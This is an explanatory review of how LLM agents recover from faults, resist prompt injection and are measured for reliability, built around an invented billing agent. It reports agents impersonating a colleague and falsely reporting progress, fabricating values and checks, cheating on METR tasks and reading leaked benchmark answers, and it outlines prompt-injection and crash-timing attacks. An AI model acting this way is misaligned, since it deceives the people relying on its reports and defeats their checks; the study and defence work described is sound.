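# Making LLM agents reliable in use: recovery from errors, fault tolerance and resistance to hostile instructions

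## What an LLM agent is and what can disturb it

An LLM agent is a computer system that acts on someone's behalf by running a large language model (LLM) in a loop. The model, which on its own only turns text into more text, picks an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and feeds the result back, and the model picks the next one. Organisations already use such agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Researchers study how agents can recover from their mistakes, keep working when their tools break, and withstand people who try to misdirect them. This research borrows heavily from two older fields, fault-tolerant computing and computer security.

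### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the user and no tool call.

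The text that the model receives on a given pass is its context. Codex resends the whole history on each pass, so the context grows with every tool call. Every model has a limit on context length, so when the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction.

The loop also separates an agent from a fixed sequence of prompts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), counts a system as an agent only if it can act, observe the outcome and change its approach in response.

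Engineers call the software that runs the loop the harness. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, the harness determines what the model sees, what it can do, how the state of the work persists, and how the system detects and repairs errors. Some writers use "scaffold" for the parts that engineers assemble before a run starts. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) drops the distinction because in practice the harness keeps rebuilding those parts during the run.

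They also collect evidence that the same model performs very differently in different harnesses. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. With 50 tasks, that is a difference of about five solved tasks, so the exact ratio means little. But GPT-4o showed a similar gap on CORE-Bench, where it solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for them and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. A description of how well a model performs as an agent is therefore incomplete without the harness it was tested in.

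### A billing agent

Take an invented company whose billing agent handles customers' emails about payment. The harness gives the model four tools. One reads an email, one looks up an invoice in the company's accounts, one charges a customer's stored card through an outside payment service, and one sends a confirmation. A customer, Maria, writes to ask the company to charge her card for invoice 4417. If nothing goes wrong, the run looks like this:

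1. The harness builds the context from the company's instructions (charge only open invoices, and only the amount shown), the list of tools, and a notice that an email has arrived.
2. The model requests the email. The harness fetches it and appends its text to the context.
3. The model requests invoice 4417. The accounts system returns an open invoice for 180 dollars in Maria's name.
4. The model requests a charge of 180 dollars. The payment service takes the money and returns a receipt number.
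5. The model requests a confirmation email with the amount and the receipt number, and the mail service sends it.
6. The model produces a closing note for the company's records, and the loop ends.

Reading the email and the invoice changes nothing, but the charge and the confirmation are side effects, meaning changes that a tool call makes in the outside world. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides what an agent can affect into the state of the local machine, such as files and running processes, and the state of external network services. Both of the billing agent's side effects are changes to external services.

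The full record of a run is called its trajectory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) writes it as an alternating sequence *x*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, where each *x* is a state of the agent and its surroundings, each *a* is an action and each *o* is the result the agent observes. The paper defines a task by a goal *G* that the final state must satisfy, conditions *I* that must hold along the way, a set *A* of authorised actions, and a budget *B*. For Maria's request, *G* holds if invoice 4417 is paid and she has a confirmation. *I* includes the rule that no invoice is charged twice, *A* covers only her own card, and *B* might be twenty tool calls.

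The split matters because an agent can reach the goal and still do harm. If it charged another customer's card for Maria's invoice, *G* would hold at the end, and anyone who checked only *G* would count the run as a success.

A billing agent with these powers has somewhat more freedom than the customer-facing agents Reid and colleagues describe from their consultations with industry in mid-2026. Those agents mostly had narrow jobs, such as using a handbook to answer queries, and the companies gave up flexibility to keep control.

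### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to "fault", "error" and "failure", which people tend to use interchangeably. Wang and colleagues apply these definitions to agents. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which implies that somebody has to decide how far back to trace the causes.

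Suppose the company's accounts system has a bug that makes it ignore discounts. The bug is a fault, and it stays dormant until someone looks up a discounted invoice. Maria's invoice should come to 180 dollars after a discount, but the lookup returns 200. The wrong figure in the agent's context is an error. If the agent charges 200 dollars, the company has failed to deliver correct service to Maria. But if her email mentions 180 dollars, the agent may stop and ask first. Many errors disappear this way before they do any damage, and most methods for making agents robust try to make that happen more often.

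Whether an event counts as a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The accounts system failed as soon as it returned 200 dollars, and that failure is an external fault for the agent that depends on it. Avižienis and colleagues describe this kind of chain, in which the failure of one component becomes a fault in the next.

They also separate signalled failures from unsignalled ones. If the accounts system had returned an error message, the agent could have reacted to it, but a plausible wrong number comes with no warning. Unsignalled failures are also called silent failures, although Avižienis and colleagues use that phrase for a service that delivers nothing at all.

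### Where the trouble comes from

The model can choose badly even when every tool works and nobody interferes. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

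The same researchers traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to the earliest fault that led to each failure. In 42% of the runs, this was a wrong decision made despite adequate information. In another 26%, it was a fabrication, such as a fact the agent had never looked up or a check it had never performed. Faults in tool interfaces started 7% of the failures, and faults in the environment started 1%.

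These proportions probably do not carry over to a billing agent. The runs were question answering and programming tasks in sandboxes, and none changed a shared or third-party system, so little outside the agent could fail. The study also used an LLM to annotate the runs and did not measure its agreement with human annotators. The figures do support the claim that a model can ruin a run even when nothing outside it goes wrong.

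Tools and networks can also fail by accident. The payment service may time out, the accounts system may return old data, or a reply may get lost after the charge has gone through, so that Maria has paid but the agent has received no confirmation. The hardware running the model can also fail. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) injected random bit errors into models running as agents. Some of these faults produced obvious garbage. Others left the model's text fluent and its tool calls well formed but led to wrong actions, such as an unjustified update to a transaction.

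The harness can also disturb an agent. Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of an agent system called Magentic-One and found that a content filter at the model's provider had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

Finally, some people may try to make the agent misbehave. Anyone can write to the billing agent, and the harness places the text of each email in the same context as the company's own instructions. An attacker can therefore put an order in an email, such as to send a refund to a new card, and hope that the model obeys it, which is called prompt injection. Gertler and colleagues cite a reported vulnerability in Cursor, a coding tool, when connected to a database service. Cursor handled text from users in the same way as trusted commands, so a stranger's text could trigger database operations that only the agent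 had permission to carry out.

Avižienis and colleagues call an attack a malicious external fault. It usually needs a vulnerability to succeed, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. The billing agent is vulnerable because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The attacker's email does harm by leading the model to make a wrong decision, so one source of trouble can act through another.

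### Accidents and attacks

An accident and an attack can leave identical traces in a log, but they require different reasoning because accidents occur at some rate, while an attacker chooses the input and the timing.

For accidents, the natural measure is an average. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the standard formula for a simple case, in which the system always responds to the same input in the same way:

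probability of failure = Σ *P*(*x*) · *F*(*x*)

The sum runs over all possible inputs *x*. *P*(*x*) is how often an input occurs in use, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. Suppose one email in 100,000 happens to contain wording that makes the billing agent charge the wrong amount. At 1,000 emails a day, that is about one wrong charge every hundred days, which the company may decide to accept.

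An attacker who discovers the wording will use it every time. *P*(*x*) then no longer describes the habits of customers, so the average is no longer meaningful. The important questions are whether any input with *F*(*x*) = 1 exists and how hard it is to find.

Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were so rare that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Someone concerned only with accidents would do better to fix the five-year fault and leave the hundred alone, but an attacker may need only one of the hundred. Zhao therefore treats reliability claims as a complement to security arguments, not a replacement for them.

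Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), compared designing security protocols to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in his foreword to *Security Engineering*, contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random errors and mistakes.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can time a crash to make an agent pay twice. A user asks the agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent does so, then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the agent to a state saved before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob again. An accidental crash would have this effect only if it happened in the short interval between the payment and the next saved state. Bob can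 cause a crash in that interval every time, and he can repeat the attack.

The right remedy therefore depends on the disturbance. It makes sense to retry after a dropped connection, since the next attempt will probably go through, but retrying with a hostile email still in the context gives the attacker another chance to manipulate the agent.

### What agents change

Banks and payment services have dealt with repeated requests for decades, usually by using a reference number. A program that crashes and restarts sends the same request with the same number, so the bank recognises the duplicate. In the scenario that Zheng and colleagues describe, the model had made up the reference itself. After the restore, it wrote the request again with a new reference, so the bank treated it as a separate transfer and paid Bob twice.

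Wang and colleagues list three ways in which agents give old problems of dependable computing a new form. One is that an agent's requests are generated, so they can differ from run to run. Some of this variation is deliberate, since models normally pick each piece of text partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the variation, because rounding differences in the graphics processors can still lead to different text, as Zheng and colleagues point out. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) isolates the model's variation by using ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between two runs had to come from the model.

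Another change is that much of the agent's state is text with a meaning. Ordinary software can check that a stored record hasn't been altered by using a checksum, a short number computed from the data, but this doesn't show whether the record was true to begin with. Suppose Maria disputes an invoice, and the context holds a note that nobody has checked her claim yet. When the conversation grows long, the harness compacts it, and the summary wrongly lists her claim as verified. The summary would pass a checksum test, but the agent would still act on false information. Wang and colleagues warn of this change from "not checked" to "verified" and recommend storing facts with their source and uncertainty.

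The last item on their list, and the least new of the three, is that an agent's effects reach services it does not control. Designers of distributed systems have long known that restoring one machine does not undo what it has already sent to another. Agents make the problem more pressing, partly because agent frameworks often don't record which effects have already gone out. If the company restores the billing agent to its state before step 4, the agent's context no longer shows the charge, but the charge is still on Maria's card.

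## Why a capable agent can still be unreliable

Developers usually test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and report the share it completes under normal conditions. That share measures the agent's capability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" to describe whether an agent behaves the same way from run to run, withstands disturbances, fails predictably and limits the harm its failures cause. They argue that a capable agent can lack any of these properties.

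### What a success rate leaves out

An agent's success rate is an average over tasks and runs. Two agents with the same rate can differ in which runs fail, how much a small disturbance lowers the rate, and how much damage a failure does. A company needs to know these things, as well as the success rate, before it lets an agent act on its own.

Suppose the company tests two billing agents, and each handles 98 emails out of 100 correctly. The steady agent fails only on disputes over foreign-currency invoices, where it asks the customer a needless question. The erratic agent fails on two emails that have nothing in common, and both times it charges the wrong card. The company can send foreign-currency disputes to a clerk and leave the rest to the steady agent, but it can't predict which emails the erratic agent will get wrong.

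The weakest premise is that deployment depends on reliability. If a clerk approves every charge before it goes out, the erratic agent mainly wastes the clerk's time, and the company mostly needs to know the agent's average performance. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, and think human review explains why coding assistants spread so widely despite imperfect reliability. The argument is stronger when people check less of what the agent does.

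They also grant that an agent with 100% accuracy would be consistent, but it still might not be safe. In one of their examples, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has already given a booking reference. A benchmark that checks only the booking would count this as a success.

Reliability engineers use an older definition, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition transfers to agents yet, because people disagree about whether a right result reached by an unsafe route is a failure, nobody can list the inputs an agent will meet, and the software around the agent keeps changing. These doubts apply more to a general assistant than to a billing agent. A company with years of customer emails could estimate how often each kind arrives,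 as Zhao's formula for the probability of failure requires.

### One success in eight, or eight in eight

Researchers use two measures to bring out the variation between runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then for a single task

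pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

and the benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

An erratic agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass@8 above 99.99% but a pass^8 of only 17%. A steady agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 80% on both measures. A benchmark that ran each task once would give both agents about 80%.

Which measure matters depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer who can test eight versions of a patch and discard the broken ones cares about pass@8. If the billing agent charges Maria once a month, she cares about pass^8, because every failed attempt affects her card.

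Real agents fall between these two extremes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had even odds on each mixed task, its average success rate would be about 50% and its pass^8 about 33%. If it had even odds on every task, the average would still be 50%, but pass^8 would be 0.4%.

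### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their February 2026 preprint had covered 14. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

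The team ran each task five times. In further runs, it reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the tools and their data. It asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and used an LLM to check the run records for broken rules. This gave twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
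|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the mix of actions, in the order of actions, and in cost and time |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

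For outcome consistency, the team takes the share of runs *p̂* that succeeded on each task, computes

(2*p̂* − 1)²

and averages over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. Consistent failure therefore counts as much as consistent success. Five runs are also few. An agent with an 80% chance on every task should score 0.36, but with five runs it would average 0.49, because luck makes some sets of runs agree.

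The robustness metrics divide the accuracy under a disturbance by the normal accuracy, with a ceiling of 1:

min(Acc_disturbed / Acc_normal, 1)

If rewording the instructions lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 68%, the agent scores 0.85 (68/80). Because the score compares only overall accuracy, it doesn't show when rewording changes which tasks the agent fails but not how many.

The Brier score compares the stated confidence *c* with the outcome *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

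1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

An agent that states 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Calibration means that tasks given 90% confidence succeed about 90% of the time. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. A billing agent that stated 80% for every email and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which emails a clerk should see.

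Rabanser and colleagues score safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the product from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a grave one 1. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out of it because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

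### What the tests found

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results for all 15 agents. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, so agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others. They were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the team attributes to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

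Tool failures did little harm, and 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy. Most of these failures were signalled, such as by timeouts and error messages, and silent failures are a harder test. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning did more damage, with scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96.

Calibration has improved a good deal in recent models, but discrimination has not improved consistently. The agents' discrimination scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is what an agent would get by assigning its confidence at random. The most accurate agent, at 80%, scored 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures.

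On safety, the newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is among the worst errors a billing agent can make.

Rabanser and colleagues list several reasons these results might mislead. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the team used only one harness for each. The LLM that judged safety may itself be unreliable, and another team might reasonably have picked different metrics. They also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy. Using a single harness seems the most serious limitation, since the same model can score several times higher in one harness than in another. The τ-bench results also rest on so few tasks that each makes up almost 4% of the score.

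A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, added that the metrics may overlap, so the overall score could count some properties twice. The reviewer also pointed out that an LLM's stated confidence can depend on how one asks for it.

The preprint also had an error in its formula for outcome consistency, which gave zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as a near-even split. Several readers noticed, and the final version uses the formula above. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in the task's folder and from public websites, and blocked both routes. The main finding held after these corrections, but such measurements are still new.

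### One score taken apart

Princeton's *Agent* page on GPT-5.5 shows how much the overall score can conceal. On the benchmark where the model was less accurate (62.8%), it scored 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness:

(0.61 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.79

On the other benchmark, where its accuracy was 79.5%, the three scores were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.97, and the overall score was 0.89. The average overall score across the two benchmarks was 0.84.

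A company that saw only the 0.84 would miss the 0.61. The overall score is an average, so it has the same weakness as a success rate. Robustness raises the total for almost every agent, since none of the 15 scored below 0.84 on it. For the billing agent, the company would do better to look first at outcome consistency, discrimination and the record of wrong charges.

In the update to the tracker, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two new Gemini models were all clearly more accurate than earlier models. Their reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

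### Whether better models will be enough

Many people would argue that these problems will disappear as models improve, and the tracker's figures partly support this. Across the 15 agents, more accurate agents tend to be more reliable overall, with a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is mainly because their stated confidence is closer to the truth. Accuracy correlates with predictability at 0.93, but with consistency at only 0.54 and robustness at 0.31.

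Part of that link is automatic, because an agent that always stated its overall success rate as its confidence would get a Brier score of 0.75 at a 50% success rate and 0.95 at 95%.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy also depends partly on how the gains are measured. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks and had a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate completed 80% and scored 0.85. Between them, the share of failed tasks fell by three quarters and the shortfall from a perfect reliability score of 1 fell by half. Reliability still lags by this measure, but the lag is smaller than it looks from the raw gains of 63 percentage points in accuracy and 0.16 in reliability.

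Rabanser and colleagues answer that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect, and they expect agents to stay far from perfect because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. This is a fair answer for general-purpose agents, but it is less convincing for the billing agent, whose job does not get harder when somebody publishes a new benchmark. A better model might get close enough to perfect on a narrow job.

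The longer the task, the more reliable each step has to be. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one error ruins the task, then an agent completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 99.9% raises that to 90%.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used a similar argument in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around and drew a more hopeful conclusion. They asked how long a task can be if the agent is to complete it with probability *s*:

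*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a success rate of 50%, *H* is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. This improvement would look negligible on a benchmark of short tasks, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times longer.

In one test of how well models carry out long tasks, each model had a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and almost every model got the first step right. When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones.

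Reasoning greatly improved performance. In another test, where models could reason before answering and received all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and still be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be about 99.99% and Gemini's about 99.8%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would account for the gap between them. These models are from 2025, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on this task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

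### Where independence fails

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that one error is fatal and that errors have nothing to do with each other. Agents can break both assumptions.

If an agent noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its errors before they did harm, 99% accuracy per step would be equivalent to 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%. This depends on the agent noticing each error while it can still be undone. A wrong figure in a draft email is easy to fix, but a charge on the wrong card has already affected the customer.

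Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues inserted a chosen share of wrong answers into the history of the adding task, then measured the models' accuracy on turn 100. Models without reasoning, including those with over 200 billion parameters, were less accurate when their history contained more errors. This may be because a model trained to continue a text will continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

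This effect makes bad runs worse, but it cannot make flawless runs rarer than *p*ⁿ predicts, because it starts only after the first error. Suppose the billing agent works through 100 batches of 100 invoices and gets 1% of the invoices wrong, which makes 100 errors. If the errors are independent, about 37 batches will be clean and most of the others will contain one or two errors. If one error leads to another, all 100 might fall into ten batches, which leaves 90 clean. The formula would then greatly underestimate the number of clean batches and would not show that the other ten averaged ten errors each.

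### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures progress on longer and more realistic tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time a human expert would need for tasks that an agent completes half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent may work much faster. The paper estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was around 12 hours.

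Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an agent that handles other people's money. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. If agents had a constant chance of error per minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth. This is probably because an agent always solves some tasks of a given length and never solves others.

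METR finds that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. This supports the view that reliability improves as models get better, but with a delay. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, an 80% horizon as long as GPT-5's would take about 17 months to reach the length of GPT-5's 50% horizon.

The delay for a 99% horizon is unknown. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two horizons would give a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but that figure is only an illustration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the real curve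 has a different shape.

Long time horizons have also become harder to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. It also describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A measure of capability can therefore depend heavily on whether reaching a goal by forbidden means counts as success.

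METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used them for METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

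Work inside companies may be even harder for agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons based on METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from a separate index of capability, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. Still, METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check.

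Better models will probably remove many of the billing agent's errors of reasoning and execution, but they cannot supply missing information. If the payment service's reply gets lost, even a perfect reasoner has to query the service to find out whether the charge went through.

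## Whether agents notice that a step has gone wrong

When something goes wrong partway through a task, an agent has to notice the problem, work out the cause, change its plan and still reach the goal. The billing agent could fail at any one of these stages:

- It doesn't notice. The accounts system returns 200 dollars for Maria's 180-dollar invoice, and the agent charges her 200.
- It notices but gets the cause wrong. The payment service rejects Maria's expired card, and the agent takes this for a network fault and waits for it to clear.
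- It knows the cause but doesn't change course. It records that the accounts system is down, then keeps requesting the same invoice until it runs out of tool calls, although Maria attached a copy to her email.
- It does all of this well and still misses the goal. It asks Maria for a new card, and she never replies.

An agent can also reach the goal without noticing that a step went wrong, for example if the accounts system returns an old copy of an invoice but the invoice hasn't changed since. Each of the four failures needs a different fix.

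### Loud and silent faults

A loud fault comes with an error message, while a silent one does not. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how often agents notice each kind. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a trading platform, in 1,920 trials overall. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a renamed parameter, or returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. An LLM read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The LLM did not know which trials contained a fault.

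Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so they would probably have done so in some of the wrong-value trials even if the value had been right. The rates were almost identical for the three faults that produced an error message, although each requires a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay less attention to the content of a result.

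Failing to notice a wrong value seemed to do little harm to the outcome. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9%. But this measure covers only the state of the environment. If the billing agent told Maria the wrong balance, no record would change, and the run would count as recovered.

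Agents recover from silent faults less often when they have to find a way around them. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark in which faults are either loud or silent and either disappear on a retry or persist. Even with a prompt that warned of tool failures, agents recovered from 81% of the loud faults that a retry would fix, but only 28% of the silent ones. When faults persisted, agents recovered from 38% of the loud ones and 18% of the silent ones.

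The warning in the ToolMaze prompt helped some models a great deal. It raised the share of tasks with temporary silent faults that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 7% to 43%. But Kraishan found no benefit from an instruction to check each result. Kraishan tested only one pair of models, and the ToolMaze prompt also described how to recover, which may explain the difference.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 percentage points on fault-free tasks but only 5 points in recovery. Six models from several developers are too few to establish a general law, but the result gives little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

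Automatic retries, a common remedy for faults that raise an error, don't help with faults that raise none. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests agents on 120 fault scenarios. In one, the task asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of five agents presented it as current, even though the tool's reply included the year. When the researchers added automatic retries to the weakest agent, it went from passing 3 of 10 timeout scenarios to all 10. On outdated data, it still passed only 3 or 4 of 10, whichever remedy they tried.

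Ordinary software tests can miss these faults too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed a personal assistant that had been running continuously since March 2026, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. About 70% of its known silent failures were found only because a person read the output and noticed something wrong. The study covers a single system, and the 70% figure excludes any failures that went undetected.

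### Fabricated answers

A silent fault is especially dangerous when the agent bases a confident answer on it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks that used real files and databases and a local web server, with nine types of injected fault. Every task had a known correct answer and a second way to reach it. An LLM compared the final answers from 2,100 runs with the correct ones. It counted an answer as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

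| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost as accurate as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

The type of fault mattered even more than the model. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with truncated data, more than with any other fault. The real effect is probably larger, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents failed honestly 78.1% of the time.

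The researchers then kept the fault at the same point in each task and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit refusal. This is good evidence that the content of the tool's reply causes much of the difference.

When a tool returned partial or garbled data, agents usually accepted it, which Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion". They repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, so it appears that fabrication does not usually follow many failed retries.

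### Checking answers against tool outputs

The same researchers built a monitor that checks an agent's final answer in four stages:

1. Code extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in the tools' outputs. If none of them appears there, the monitor sends the answer back.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the retrieved rows and sends the answer back if the two differ. The monitor does this before it rejects any value as missing, because a correct total need not appear in any tool's output.
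4. An LLM checks whether the answer addresses the question that the task asked.

The agent can revise its answer once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily ruin a correct answer. An early version of the monitor asked an LLM whether the answer was a fabrication. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so the researchers moved most of the monitor's work to code.

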